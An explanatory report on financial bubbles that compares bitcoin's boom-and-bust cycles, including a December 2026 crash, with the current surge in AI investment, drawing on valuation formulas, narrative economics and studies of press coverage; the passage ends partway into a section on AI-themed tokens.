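# Lessons from cryptocurrency boom and bust cycles for forecasting AI investment

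## What is a financial bubble, and what happened in crypto's booms and busts?

A financial bubble is a period in which an asset's price stays well above its fundamental value because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. People commonly apply the word to British railway shares in the 1840s, internet companies in the late 1990s, and cryptocurrencies, whose prices have soared and collapsed several times since 2011. Investment in artificial intelligence has grown very fast since late 2022, and many people now ask whether it will collapse too. They usually point to bubble signs, which are features that past bubbles had in common, such as heavy speculation by retail investors (individuals who invest their own money). These signs don't prove that an asset is in a bubble. Proving that would require comparing its price with its fundamental value, which is often very hard to estimate.

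### Fundamental value and the bubble part of a price

Fundamental value is what an asset's expected future cash is worth to its owner today, after a discount for time and risk. The discount is there because a dollar in hand can earn a return in the meantime, and because a promised dollar may never arrive. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI is in a bubble, use the standard discounted cash flow formula. In slightly simpler notation than theirs it is

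$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{C_t}{(1+r)^t} + \frac{V_T}{(1+r)^T}$$

where $C_t$ is the cash the asset pays in year $t$, $r$ is the yearly return that investors require for an asset of this risk, and $V_T$ (the "terminal value") is the worth, at the end of year $T$, of all the cash that comes after it. Take a share that pays $10 at the end of every year forever, and investors who require 10%:

- Cash in year 1: $10 / 1.10 = $9.09
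- Cash in year 2: $10 / 1.10² = $8.26
- All later cash, worth $100 at the end of year 2: $100 / 1.10² = $82.64

The later cash is worth $100 at that point because $10 a year forever, discounted at 10%, is worth $10 / 0.10. The three lines add up to $100, apart from rounding. More than four fifths of that comes from the last line, which covers cash arriving at least three years from now.

Now suppose the share trades at $150. Economists split the price $P$ into a fundamental part and a bubble part,

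$$P = F + B$$

so here $B$ is $50. Why would anyone who knows this pay $150? Because they may be able to sell for more. Wang and Chen take this intuition from the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote in 1990 that a bubble exists if the price is high today only because investors expect it to be higher tomorrow. In the simplest model, where investors don't mind risk and always require the same return, the bubble part has to grow by that return on average, since otherwise the buyer would do better elsewhere. The $50 has to become $55 within a year. If buyers also see a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts during the year and $B$ drops to zero, then it has to reach $68.75 in the case where it survives (four fifths of $68.75 is $55). So the buyer at $150 isn't necessarily making a mistake, and a bubble that people know to be fragile has to rise faster than one they trust.

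Better-informed investors may not be able to push the price back down by short selling, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later, hopefully for less. In the example, the price has a four-in-five chance of rising to $168.75 over the year, which would leave the short seller down $18.75 plus the $10 payment they owe to the share's lender. They may then have to put up more cash or give up the position before the bubble bursts. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made the general argument in 1997 under the name "limits to arbitrage". Edward Miller had pointed out in 1977 that optimists set the price where short selling is difficult, since pessimists can only stay away. Some professionals who recognise a bubble prefer to hold the asset and try to sell before everyone else.

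So far we have assumed that everyone knows $F$ is $100. Suppose instead that some investors expect the yearly payment to grow by 5% a year forever. The formula then gives $10 / (0.10 − 0.05) = $200, so to them the same share is a bargain at $150. That price is fair if growth is about 3.3% a year, so whether there is a bubble depends on a small disagreement about growth over many decades. For a new technology, reasonable guesses about growth differ by far more than that.

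Wang and Chen measure the gap as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of estimated fundamental value, and call it "residual exuberance". They concede that a large gap may only mean that the analyst left out some source of growth. They draw here on an objection from Eugene Fama, a long-standing sceptic about bubbles, that any test for overpricing also tests the model that produced the "right" price. When the market price and the model's price differ, either could be wrong. (Statistical tests that use only the path of prices avoid estimating $F$, but have other problems.) Fama's objection is a good reason to doubt confident claims about a particular share on a particular day, but a weaker reason to give up on the concept of a bubble, because some assets have cash flows that one can at least argue about, and others have close to none.

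### Cryptocurrencies, and why the formula hardly applies to them

A cryptocurrency is a digital currency whose units are entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers copy and update with no bank in charge. An owner spends units by signing a transaction with a secret key. Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, started in 2009, and its software caps the supply at 21 million coins. Developers and companies have since created a huge number of other tokens, which are tradable units of a cryptocurrency or other blockchain project.

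Most tokens give their holders no claim on profits. Bitcoin has no company behind it, no customers and no dividend, so $C_t$ is zero in every year. The terminal value is also zero, unless it includes what a later buyer might pay. Taken literally, the formula implies that bitcoin's fundamental value is zero and its whole price is a bubble, and some economists accept that conclusion.

The usual reply, which seems right, is that gold and banknotes pay no cash either, and people hold them because they are useful for paying or for storing wealth. Bitcoin has similar uses. For instance, a holder can send it across a border without a bank's permission. In principle, one could estimate the yearly dollar value of that convenience and enter it as $C_t$. But there is no agreed way to do this, and the result could be almost any number, depending on how many people one imagines using bitcoin as a store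 of wealth in 2050. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether bitcoin is overpriced at $40,000 or cheap at $120,000.

Some tokens do pass trading fees on to their holders, and owners of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, can earn rewards by locking up coins to help run its network. But much of that reward is newly issued ether, which dilutes the holdings of owners who don't take part.

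### Bitcoin's cycles since 2011

With no cash flows to anchor it, the price has swung enormously. The drawdown in the table is the percentage fall from the peak to the lowest point that followed. Prices before 2017 are approximate because exchanges were small and their prices often differed by several percent.

| Peak | Trough | Drawdown | Time from peak to a new high |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011, about $32 | November 2011, about $2 | 94% | about 1¾ years |
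| Late 2013, about $1,150 | January 2015, about $170 | 85% | about 3¼ years |
| December 2017, about $19,800 | December 2018, about $3,200 | 84% | about 3 years |
| November 2021, about $69,000 | November 2022, about $15,500 | 78% | about 2⅓ years |
| October 2025, about $126,000 | 5 December 2026, about $40,900 (lowest so far) | 68% | no new high as of 5 December 2026 |

In 2011, press coverage of Silk Road, an online drug market that took payment in bitcoin, brought in the first wave of outside buyers. A hack of Mt. Gox, the exchange where most trading took place, helped drive them away. Chinese demand fed much of bitcoin's rise in late 2013, until China's central bank barred banks from dealing in it and Mt. Gox went bankrupt. The 2017 boom drew in retail investors worldwide and came with a rush of "initial coin offerings", in which new projects raised money by selling their own tokens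 to the public. Very low interest rates and purchases by companies and funds pushed up the price in 2021, before rates rose and two large crypto businesses, Terra and FTX, collapsed in 2022. The latest rise followed the US approval of exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin in January 2024, which let people buy it through an ordinary brokerage account. It also followed heavy corporate buying and the arrival of a US government friendlier to crypto.

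Each of these falls was a crash, if a crash is a drop of 40% or more and a correction is a drop of more than 10%. Each drawdown has been shallower than the last, and the gains from peak to peak have also shrunk. The 2013 peak was about 36 times the previous one, the 2017 peak 17 times, the 2021 peak 3.5 times and the 2025 peak 1.8 times. One would expect this as a market grows, but five cases, one of them unfinished, are weak evidence for any rule.

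The last column is also more flattering than it looks. Bitcoin is the token that survived, and a great many of the tokens that people bought in 2017 and 2021 never came near their old highs again. Nor does a recovery show that the earlier peak was sound, since the price of an asset with no cash flow can come back simply because a new crowd of buyers has turned up. (The converse holds as well: a crash doesn't prove that there was a bubble, because bad news can lower $F$.)

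### The fall of December 2026

Bitcoin's latest decline has come in several stages. Liu (2026), in the Xinhua news agency dispatch *比特币价格跌破5万美元整数关口*, reports that the price reached a record of about $126,000 in October 2025. By early June 2026 it had fallen below $61,000. Ingham (2026), in *Bitcoin suffers worst week since FTX collapse*, connects that drop with a sale by Strategy, a company that had bought vast amounts of bitcoin and pledged never to sell. The price recovered to about $80,000 by the beginning of November, then fell again. Cabral (2026), in *Bitcoin nears three-year low as AI encryption fears grow*, traces this second fall to the theft of $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October.

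On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that findings by several AI companies could pose a significant threat to widely used encryption. The next day bitcoin fell from more than $59,000 to about $51,000, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. On 5 December it fell as low as $40,906.74, its lowest level since January 2024, according to Coin Metrics data in Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026). It recovered to about $42,900 later that day.

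The fear concerns the signatures that prove ownership. Anyone who could work out a secret key from the public information on the blockchain could spend its coins. It is unclear whether AI has brought this closer, because the NSA and the companies have not disclosed the discoveries. US agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Cameron Winklevoss, a co-founder of the crypto exchange Gemini, objected that the worry is about a mathematical curve called P-256, while Bitcoin uses another, secp256k1. But the two curves belong to the same family, and without the details outsiders can't tell how much the difference protects Bitcoin.

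Geoff Kendrick of the bank Standard Chartered raised what looks like a more serious problem. Bitcoin has no management that could order a switch to stronger signatures, and its last upgrade took three years. Kendrick cut the bank's 2027 bitcoin forecast from $200,000 to $100,000 in one day, which suggests that such forecasts have a weak basis. A rumour about a mathematical breakthrough at OpenAI added to the alarm, and Inquisitr reports that bitcoin kept falling after the company denied it.

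The crash had causes besides encryption. Bitcoin had already fallen about 53% from its record by 2 December, and it lost 31% of its remaining value in the three days after the warning. *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 for first time since 2024* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times, also attributes the crash to expected rises in US interest rates and to investors leaving risky assets because of trouble in AI shares. Those shares were falling in the same week, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 2.36% on 4 December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Some of the same investors apparently sell both bitcoin and AI shares when they get nervous, so bitcoin's fifth bust is not a fully independent precedent for AI.

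Bitcoin produces no cash flow, so in terms of the formula, the warning changed people's guesses about whether later buyers would come. A share that reliably pays $10 a year has some price at which an investor would happily hold it and never sell. Bitcoin has no such price that anyone can calculate, and a buyer at $40,907 depends on the next buyer just as much as one at $126,000 did.

### Who invests in AI, and in what

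The AI boom began in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the investment comes from large cloud companies, venture funds, lenders and shareholders.

Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google spend the most. Their money goes into capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and the chips in them. A Goldman Sachs model that Wang and Chen cite puts AI-related capital expenditure at about $765 billion in 2026, rising to about $1.6 trillion a year by 2031. Both figures are estimates, and the second is only as reliable as the model's baseline assumptions. Sales at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, provide a rough check on the first. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. At that rate, its data-centre sales would be about $300 billion a year,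 or two fifths of Goldman's estimate for 2026, not counting what companies spend on buildings and power.

Venture funds, as well as chip and cloud companies, buy stakes in young private AI companies. These include laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic and the many firms that build products on their models. Stanford University's AI Index counts $285.9 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2025. Adding this to the capital expenditure would count some activity twice. If a laboratory raises a billion dollars and spends it on computing power from a cloud company, which builds a data centre to supply it, both totals include much the same activity.

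Banks, bond buyers and private credit funds lend to companies that build data centres, including CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Shareholders in Nvidia and the cloud companies mostly buy existing shares, so their money goes to the previous owner, as it does when someone buys a bitcoin. However, a high share price makes it cheaper for a company to raise new funds.

These investors depend on resale to very different degrees. A cloud company earns its money back if customers rent its machines for long enough, and a lender needs to be repaid with interest. A venture fund normally gets its return by selling its stake, either on the stock market or to a later investor, so $B$ can grow most there. Wang and Chen drew a similar distinction in May 2026. They saw prices substantially supported by actual revenue at the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure, and bubble-like pricing at highly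 valued private laboratories, application firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects.

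## Are AI valuations driven by stories, as crypto's were?

Whether a share is a bargain or a bubble can depend on a percentage point or two of growth over several decades. Nobody has data on future growth, so investors rely on stories, such as that bitcoin will replace central banks or that AI will do most office work. Stories clearly moved some crypto-related prices in 2017, because those prices jumped when nothing had changed about the cash investors could expect to receive. Some AI-related prices, mostly those of small companies, have moved in the same way. It is much harder to tell whether stories drive the valuations of Nvidia or OpenAI, because the stories about them may be right.

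### Stories as epidemics

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, argues in *Narrative Economics* (2019) that stories spread roughly the way diseases do, and that they affect prices and spending. His opening example is Bitcoin. Few buyers understood the cryptography, but they passed on a story about an anonymous inventor who had vanished, a currency beyond the reach of governments, and ordinary people who got rich by buying early.

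The model comes from epidemiology. Let $S$ be the share of people who haven't heard the story, $I$ the share who are telling it, and $R$ the share who have lost interest. Then

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

where $\beta$ is the number of people that one teller would win over per month if nobody had heard the story yet, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which tellers lose interest. Suppose $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5. At first almost everyone is a new listener, so the number of tellers grows quickly. It peaks when $S$ has fallen to $\gamma/\beta$, or one quarter. After that the story fades, because three quarters of people have already heard it. Nobody has to refute it.

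This matters for any asset whose buyers plan to resell, since the bubble part of the price needs a steady supply of new buyers. Shiller also adds a feedback from prices. *Bubbles Talk* (Chen, Bredin and Potì, 2023) quotes his definition of a speculative bubble as a situation in which "news of price increases spurs investor ...", which spreads and draws in more speculators. In the model's terms, changes in price move $\beta$ in the same direction.

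One can fit such a curve to almost anything after the fact, but no one knows how to measure $\beta$ for a new story in advance. Chen and colleagues turned market news into measures such as the volume of coverage, its tone, and how far articles disagreed, and used them to predict statistical measures of bubbles. Most of the news measures helped, and models that included them predicted better than models without them on data held back for testing. But they don't claim to have shown that stories cause bubbles, because in their causal diagram events and company results influence both what people say and what they will pay. If a chip maker doubles its profits, it gets excited coverage and a higher share price, and the coverage would look like a cause of the higher price even if investors had read only the accounts.

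A better test is to find a case where the story changed but expected cash flows didn't. If the price jumped, the story probably caused the jump, especially if the price later fell back.

### Name changes and token sales

On 21 December 2017, Long Island Iced Tea Corp, a small American drinks company, announced that it would rename itself Long Blockchain Corp and look for opportunities in blockchain technology. Its shares closed 183% higher that day, although it had no blockchain business. The company never got one running, and Nasdaq delisted it in 2018. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later charged three people with insider trading ahead of the announcement.

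A single absurd case could be a fluke, but *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (2019), by Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin, found a more general effect. They took the first regulatory filing in which each US-listed company mentioned blockchain, and separated companies that only talked about a possible move into the technology from those that already had some business in it. Shares of companies in the first group jumped in the days around the filing, and jumped more when bitcoin had been rising, but lost most of the gain over the next month. The link to bitcoin suggests that investors were responding to the story rather than to likely earnings, because last week's bitcoin price has very little to do with whether a company without any blockchain staff will earn money from blockchain.

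Investors also rewarded companies for changing their names during the dot-com boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares beat comparable ones by about 74%, and the gain was similar whether or not the company did much business on the internet. The gains didn't fade in the following months, while the boom continued, so a price driven by a story doesn't necessarily reverse quickly. Cooper, Rau and others found that after the crash, companies' shares gained when they dropped such names.

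Token sales let promoters raise money directly on a story. Before an initial coin offering, a project typically had little to show except a white paper describing what it planned to build. The largest sale, for a blockchain called EOS, raised about $4 billion between June 2017 and June 2018. Its purchase agreement stated that the tokens had no rights, uses or purpose, but buyers evidently expected to be able to resell them.

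*Digital Tulips?* (2018), by Hugo Benedetti and Leonard Kostovetsky, covers about 4,000 planned and completed token offerings. Buyers whose tokens reached an exchange earned an average of 179% between the sale and the opening price on the first day of trading, over an average of 16 days. Benedetti and Kostovetsky counted a project as surviving if its Twitter account was still active in the fifth month after the sale. Only 44.2% of projects survived by that measure, but many of the others had never reported raising any money. Among projects whose tokens reached an exchange, 84% survived. Four months is a short time, though, and an active Twitter account is weak evidence that a company is delivering what it promised.

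### Similar effects in AI

Comparable evidence on AI is thinner. It consists mostly of single cases, and people tend to remember the ones where the price jumped. On 26 January 2023, shares in the online publisher BuzzFeed more than doubled after news that it would use OpenAI's models to help produce quizzes and other content. By May they were trading below their price before the news. A publisher can cut some costs with a chatbot, which an iced tea company could not do with a blockchain. But it is hard to believe that those savings were worth as much as the rest of the company.

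Some people have also raised money by falsely claiming to use AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had made false statements about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with raising more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the prosecutors, the app automated effectively none of the purchases, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere placed the orders by hand. These sums are tiny next to total private investment in AI, so they are very weak evidence of how investors priced the rest of it.

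Investing in AI labs that have yet to sell anything is the closest equivalent to buying crypto tokens on the strength of a white paper. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, reportedly raised $2 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product and said it didn't plan to release one before building superintelligence. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, a few months before it released its first product.

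No revenue justified those prices at the time, so in that sense they depended on a story. But these deals differ from token sales in important ways. The buyers were mostly professional funds and technology companies, who got shares with a claim on any future profits. They were also betting on people who had already helped build the leading product in the field. And if someone buys the company, investors in such rounds usually have the right to their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. A fund that pays $2 billion on those terms may well think the company is worth less than the headline valuation.

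In the interview *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble*, Pomona College economist Gary Smith applies the label "story stock" to AI shares generally. He describes a story stock as one that attracts investors because it has a great story, and argues that most AI stocks now cost far more than any plausible income could justify. His examples are bicycles and radios, which were great inventions and still produced speculative bubbles. But every new industry has a story, so having one doesn't make a stock overpriced. Smith still needs an estimate of future income to show that AI stocks are overpriced, and calling them story stocks doesn't provide one.

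### Measuring speculation in old newspapers

We can't judge from individual companies how far stories drive the market as a whole. Some economists have tried to measure this by tracking how much newspapers write about speculation.

The simplest method comes from Quinn, Turner and Walker (2025), in *Speculation in the UK, 1785-2019*. They searched 1,205,556 articles from the business section of The Times for five terms: words beginning with "speculat", "gambl" or "overtrad" (an old word for speculating), and the words "bubble" and "mania". An article scores one point for each of the five that it contains, however often it repeats it. For each month $t$ they add up the article scores $\kappa_a$ and divide by $W_t$, the number of words in the business section:

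$$\text{Index}_t = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\sum_a \kappa_a}{W_t}$$

For example, suppose a month's business pages contain 500,000 words, with 60 articles using one of the terms and five using two. The scores add up to 70, and the index is 1.4. The researchers checked headlines by hand to remove articles that only speculated about things like a chairman's retirement. They also tested whether the newspaper's vocabulary had changed over time, and found that word lists ten years apart overlapped by about 84% on average.

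The index was low until about 1825, very high until about 1890, low again until about 1967, and then rose until 2007. It tracks eras better than individual bubbles. Of the spikes before 1825, only one, in 1808, matches a speculative boom that historians recognise. Several of the others coincide with the French Revolution, and one with a failed French naval landing in Ireland. The "canal mania" of the 1790s doesn't register, possibly because hardly anyone traded canal shares. Quinn and colleagues also found that the word "bubble" has become much more common since the 1990s. Unless a forecaster comparing today's press with that of 1845 allows for this, every recent boom will look like a mania.

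High speculation also coincided with higher stock returns and faster economic growth, but banking crises became more likely after speculation had been high for several years. Interest rate cuts raised the index slowly, and the effect became statistically significant only after 33 months. If AI speculation works similarly, part of it may reflect interest rates from several years ago.

In November 2026 a more elaborate study drew wide attention by estimating a 97% chance that AI shares had been in a bubble in September. Marco Grotteria of London Business School and Afonso Monteiro and Constantine Yannelis of Cambridge conducted the study (Roush, 2026, *Business journalists and bubbles*). They used large language models to read about 796,000 articles from The Economist and to score the roughly 468,000 that discussed financial markets in some substance on features such as how intensely they described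 speculation. The team then fed the scores into three statistical models that weighted them differently (Wilkins, 2026, *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment*). The resulting index gave 94% for the run-up to the dot-com crash.

The study compared its scores with 22 known bubbles in ten countries. Techkoll's *Studie uppskattar risken för AI-bubbla till 97 procent* (2026) lists the railway mania of the 1840s and the housing boom before 2008 among them. The study found that journalists warn far too often. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a major collapse within six months, while the actual frequency was 5.7%, and the implied chance never fell below 12%. The study therefore compares the press with its own usual level of alarm, to see whether journalists, in Grotteria's words, "are warning louder than usual". The Evidence-Based Investor, a site on investing,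 holds instead that the press almost never warns of bubbles. The two views are easier to reconcile if warnings appear constantly but in small doses that readers skip.

The 97% estimate is probably not very reliable. Two other models in the same study put the probability at about 40%, according to *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026). Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one month in ten has belonged to a bubble. To raise the probability from 10% to 40%, September's articles must be 6 times as likely in a bubble month as in an ordinary month. To raise it to 97%, they must be about 290 times as likely. It's hard to see how 22 past bubbles could establish a ratio that high. The 97% estimate presumably depends on the shape of the curve that the statistical model draws beyond the range where it has much data.

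The study's record on past bubbles is also more modest than 97% suggests. According to 中财网's *AI股票9月泡沫概率高达97% 研报警示类似互联网泡沫* (2026), the index caught 74% of bubble periods. Techkoll instead describes the 74% as a share of comparisons. If Techkoll is right, the figure probably means that the index was higher in a randomly chosen bubble month than in a randomly chosen ordinary month 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That would be useful but far from decisive. The index also reduced the error in forecasts of the Nasdaq's return over the next twelve months by only 11%.

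None of the estimates gives the probability of an imminent crash, yet London Business School published them in an article by Grotteria and Othen (2026) headlined *New research suggests AI bubble bursting and to expect major market collapse*. A correct warning may also come years early. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. Shares dipped and then soared, and the crash didn't begin until March 2000. The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble* raises the possibility that talk of a bubble changes investors' behaviour at first but that they later ignore it. If so, the same number of articles warning of a bubble could mean different things at different stages of a boom.

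So the Economist study is moderate evidence that AI shares were in a bubble in September, and 40% seems a more sensible reading of it than 97%. Not all price-based tests support even that reading. One in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) found no explosive episode in the Nasdaq between 2020 and 2025.

### Why prices can soar and fall without anyone being wrong

Journalists may write about speculation because investors are being foolish, or because a new technology has made the future very hard to predict. University of Chicago economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi have shown that this kind of uncertainty can produce prices that look just like a bubble.

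Part of their argument requires only the formula for valuing a share with growing payments. For example, a share will pay $10 at the end of this year, and investors require a 10% return. Its payments are equally likely to stay flat forever or to grow by 6% a year forever. The share is worth $10 / 0.10 = $100 if payments stay flat and $10 / (0.10 − 0.06) = $250 if they grow, so a fair price today is the average, $175. An analyst who uses the average growth rate of 3% gets only about $143, and might conclude that the market has overpriced the share by $32. Compared with average growth, fast growth adds much more to the share's value than zero growth takes away, so uncertainty about growth raises the price.

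Now suppose news arrives that growth will be zero. The price crashes 43%, from $175 to $100. Yet the buyers at $175 made no mistake, since they would have gained 43% on the opposite news. 中财网 reported on 27 November 2026 that Nvidia's shares were about 48% below their peak, but a fall of that size doesn't show whether the peak was a bubble.

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Pástor and Veronesi calculated how much uncertainty about profits would justify the Nasdaq's valuation at its peak. They concluded that the amount was high but plausible, and that it could also explain why technology share prices were so volatile.

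Their 2009 paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, adds a reason for prices to fall even when the technology succeeds. At first only a few small companies use a new technology, so investors can spread the risk by owning other things. If the technology does well, the whole economy starts to depend on it, so diversification no longer helps much and investors demand a higher return. In the example, raising the required return from 10% to 12% cuts the value of the uncertain share from $175 to $125, a 29% fall without any bad news about cash. In hindsight, there was a boom and a bust around nearly every technology that changed the economy, but investors couldn't have profited from the pattern because they couldn't have known at the time that the technology would be adopted. Pástor and Veronesi found behaviour consistent with this in American railway shares before 1861 and in internet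 shares.

Economists sometimes cite the 2009 paper as a reason to expect bubbles. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (2026), for instance, cites it alongside Shiller's work to support the claim that major innovations suit "bubble dynamics". The claim is true if "bubble dynamics" means only that prices will rise and fall a lot, but in the 2009 paper's model every price equals fundamental value.

The model also has a weakness, because uncertainty about growth can justify nearly any price. If the share above had a one-in-ten chance of growing by 9% forever, that chance would add $100 to its value. Pástor and Veronesi avoid such results in their Nasdaq calculation by assuming that competition eventually removes unusual profits, but anyone using the model has to choose how soon that happens. Nor can the model explain why Long Island Iced Tea's share price rose when the company changed its name, since the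 new name gave investors no information about whether blockchain would transform the economy, let alone whether a tea company would benefit.

This suggests that the uncertainty account is a serious alternative to the bubble account for large suppliers such as Nvidia, whose profits would depend on how widely people adopt AI. It is much less convincing for a company that doubles in value because it mentions a chatbot. Laboratories without a product fall somewhere between, since a small chance of enormous profits could justify a price in the billions, but no one can check the odds. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, Krugman (2026) calls AI shares a bubble, but he admits he is less confident than he was about US housing twenty years earlier because AI is a radically new technology, and that caution seems right.

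William Goetzmann, Otto Manninen and James Tyler studied US shares from 1792 to 2024 and found that booms don't reliably predict crashes but do make both large gains and large losses more likely, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How frequent are price bubbles?*.

One could defend bitcoin's price in the same way, as a bet on a small chance that it becomes the world's main store of wealth. But bitcoin has no financial accounts that could show whether this is becoming more or less likely, so the main evidence people cite for the story is bitcoin's price. AI companies report revenue, so investors can check the story against that even while prices are falling.

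## Have crypto's promoters, investors and companies moved into AI?

Many of crypto's promoters, investors and companies have moved into AI. Crypto venture funds now buy stakes in AI companies, bitcoin miners lease sites to AI companies, and traders can buy AI-themed tokens. Critics of the AI boom often count this as a sign of a bubble because they think crypto's promoters (people and firms that gain from drawing others into an investment) promote whatever is booming. But crypto money is a very small part of AI investment, and sound industries also attract people who chase fast growth.

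### Venture funds

Paradigm, one of the largest crypto venture firms, announced a $1.2 billion fund in July 2026 to invest in AI and robotics as well as crypto, according to The Block's *Paradigm raises $1.2 billion fourth fund* (2026). It had raised venture funds of $2.5 billion in 2021 and $850 million in 2024. Haun Ventures raised $1 billion and Framework Ventures $400 million for similarly broad funds, as Weiss reports in *Framework Ventures raises $400 million for fourth fund* (2026). Variant, another crypto firm, raised $222 million for AI and crypto. Its founder, Jesse Walden, expects the job of crypto investor to disappear before the end of the decade, as Roberts reports in *Variant raises $222 million for new fund* (2026).

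Michael Anderson, a co-founder of Framework, said the firm was following the interests of the founders it knows. That may well be true, but venture firms also earn fees on the money they raise, so while bitcoin is falling and AI is booming, they have an obvious reason to mention AI when describing a new fund.

Andreessen Horowitz still raises money for crypto while investing in AI through other funds. Its crypto arm raised $2.2 billion in May 2026, and a spokesperson said that the fund was "100% dedicated" to crypto, according to Weiss (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*. That is less than half of the $4.5 billion it raised in 2022.

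The four broader funds have about $2.8 billion in total. Venture investors worldwide put $560.4 billion into companies in the first half of 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). AI start-ups took 51% of venture money in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CB Insights data in Foley's *What's new in venture capital?* (2025). If they took the same share in the first half of 2026, the four funds' total equals about 1% of what AI start-ups raised in those six months. That figure overstates the funds' share of AI investment, because they will spend their money over several years and put part of it into crypto.

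Venture investment in crypto companies rose while AI funding was soaring, so AI did not simply draw money away from crypto. Galaxy, a crypto finance company, reports in *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital* that venture investment in crypto companies came to about $20 billion in 2025, more than double the 2023 figure. S&P Global (2025) counted $37 billion of investment in generative AI companies in 2024, and OpenAI alone raised $40 billion in the first quarter of 2025.

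The picture changed in early 2026. Crypto companies raised only about $4 billion in the first quarter, and investors committed money to just eight new crypto funds, the fewest since 2020. Galaxy gives interest in AI as one reason, alongside the 2022–2023 turmoil in crypto and competition from exchange-traded funds that hold bitcoin. No one has separated these effects. (Galaxy has interests on both sides, since it trades bitcoin and leases a former mining site in Texas to the AI cloud company CoreWeave.)

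### Developers and founders

Data on people moving from crypto to AI are worse than data on money. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, reports that weekly code contributions to crypto projects have fallen 75% since early 2025, to about 210,000, and that many of the developers who left went into AI. The figures come from public code repositories, which don't show where developers went after they left.

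Electric Capital, a venture firm that tracks a wider set of projects, counted about 31,000 monthly active developers in March 2026, roughly the same as at the 2022 peak. BSC News reports that the number of developers with at least two years in crypto rose 27% over the year, while the number with less than a year fell 58%. If AI is responsible for this shift, it seems to have attracted mostly people who would otherwise have started in crypto, and few experienced crypto developers.

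Some well-known people have worked in both fields, and some of them started in AI. Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He then started an AI company, turned it into the blockchain project NEAR, and later took NEAR back towards AI. Sam Altman co-founded the crypto project Worldcoin while running OpenAI. There don't seem to be any counts of founders or paid publicists who have moved, so the evidence about them is anecdotal.

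### Mining companies

Bitcoin miners run machines around the clock to compete for newly issued coins. They need huge amounts of cheap electricity, as AI data centres do, and several have become landlords or suppliers to AI companies.

CoreWeave began in 2017 by mining ether with graphics chips. These chips can do many kinds of calculation, so the company could rent them out for other work, and it later bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips. Bitcoin miners found it harder to convert because their chips can compute only one function and are useless for AI. The miners can offer land and a working connection to the power grid, which a new site may wait years to get. Their buildings usually need to be replaced or given a costly refit, because mining machines can sit in a ventilated shed and switch off when electricity gets expensive, while AI customers want liquid cooling, fast fibre links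 and backup power.

Core Scientific, a large bitcoin miner, was in bankruptcy from December 2022 to January 2024. In June 2024 it agreed to host CoreWeave's chips for 12 years, using 200 megawatts of power. It expected about $3.5 billion in revenue from the deal, or roughly $1.5 million per megawatt per year, regardless of the price of bitcoin. Two months earlier, bitcoin's software had halved the number of new coins that miners receive, as it does about every four years, so miners had good reason to look for other business. In November 2025 two other miners signed deals with large technology companies. IREN signed a five-year contract with Microsoft worth about $9.7 billion, and Cipher signed a 15-year lease with Amazon worth about $5.5 billion.

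These companies look very different from Long Island Iced Tea, which had only a new name to offer. Applied Blockchain also changed its name, to Applied Digital, but it had sites and power that AI companies wanted to rent.

The contracts depend on both companies being able to honour them, and the converted miners still have to finish expensive buildings, often with borrowed money. On 5 November 2026, Applied Digital, Cipher and IREN shares each fell more than 14% during trading and CoreWeave fell 12%, while Amazon lost only 2.5%, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors seem to have been worried about smaller companies that have to keep raising money. The companies' origins in crypto probably weren't the reason, since Nebius, a similar AI cloud company that came out of the Russian internet group Yandex and never depended on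 mining, fell 15%.

### AI tokens

Some crypto projects sell AI-themed tokens. They typically run a marketplace for computing power or AI models, where users pay or earn in the token.

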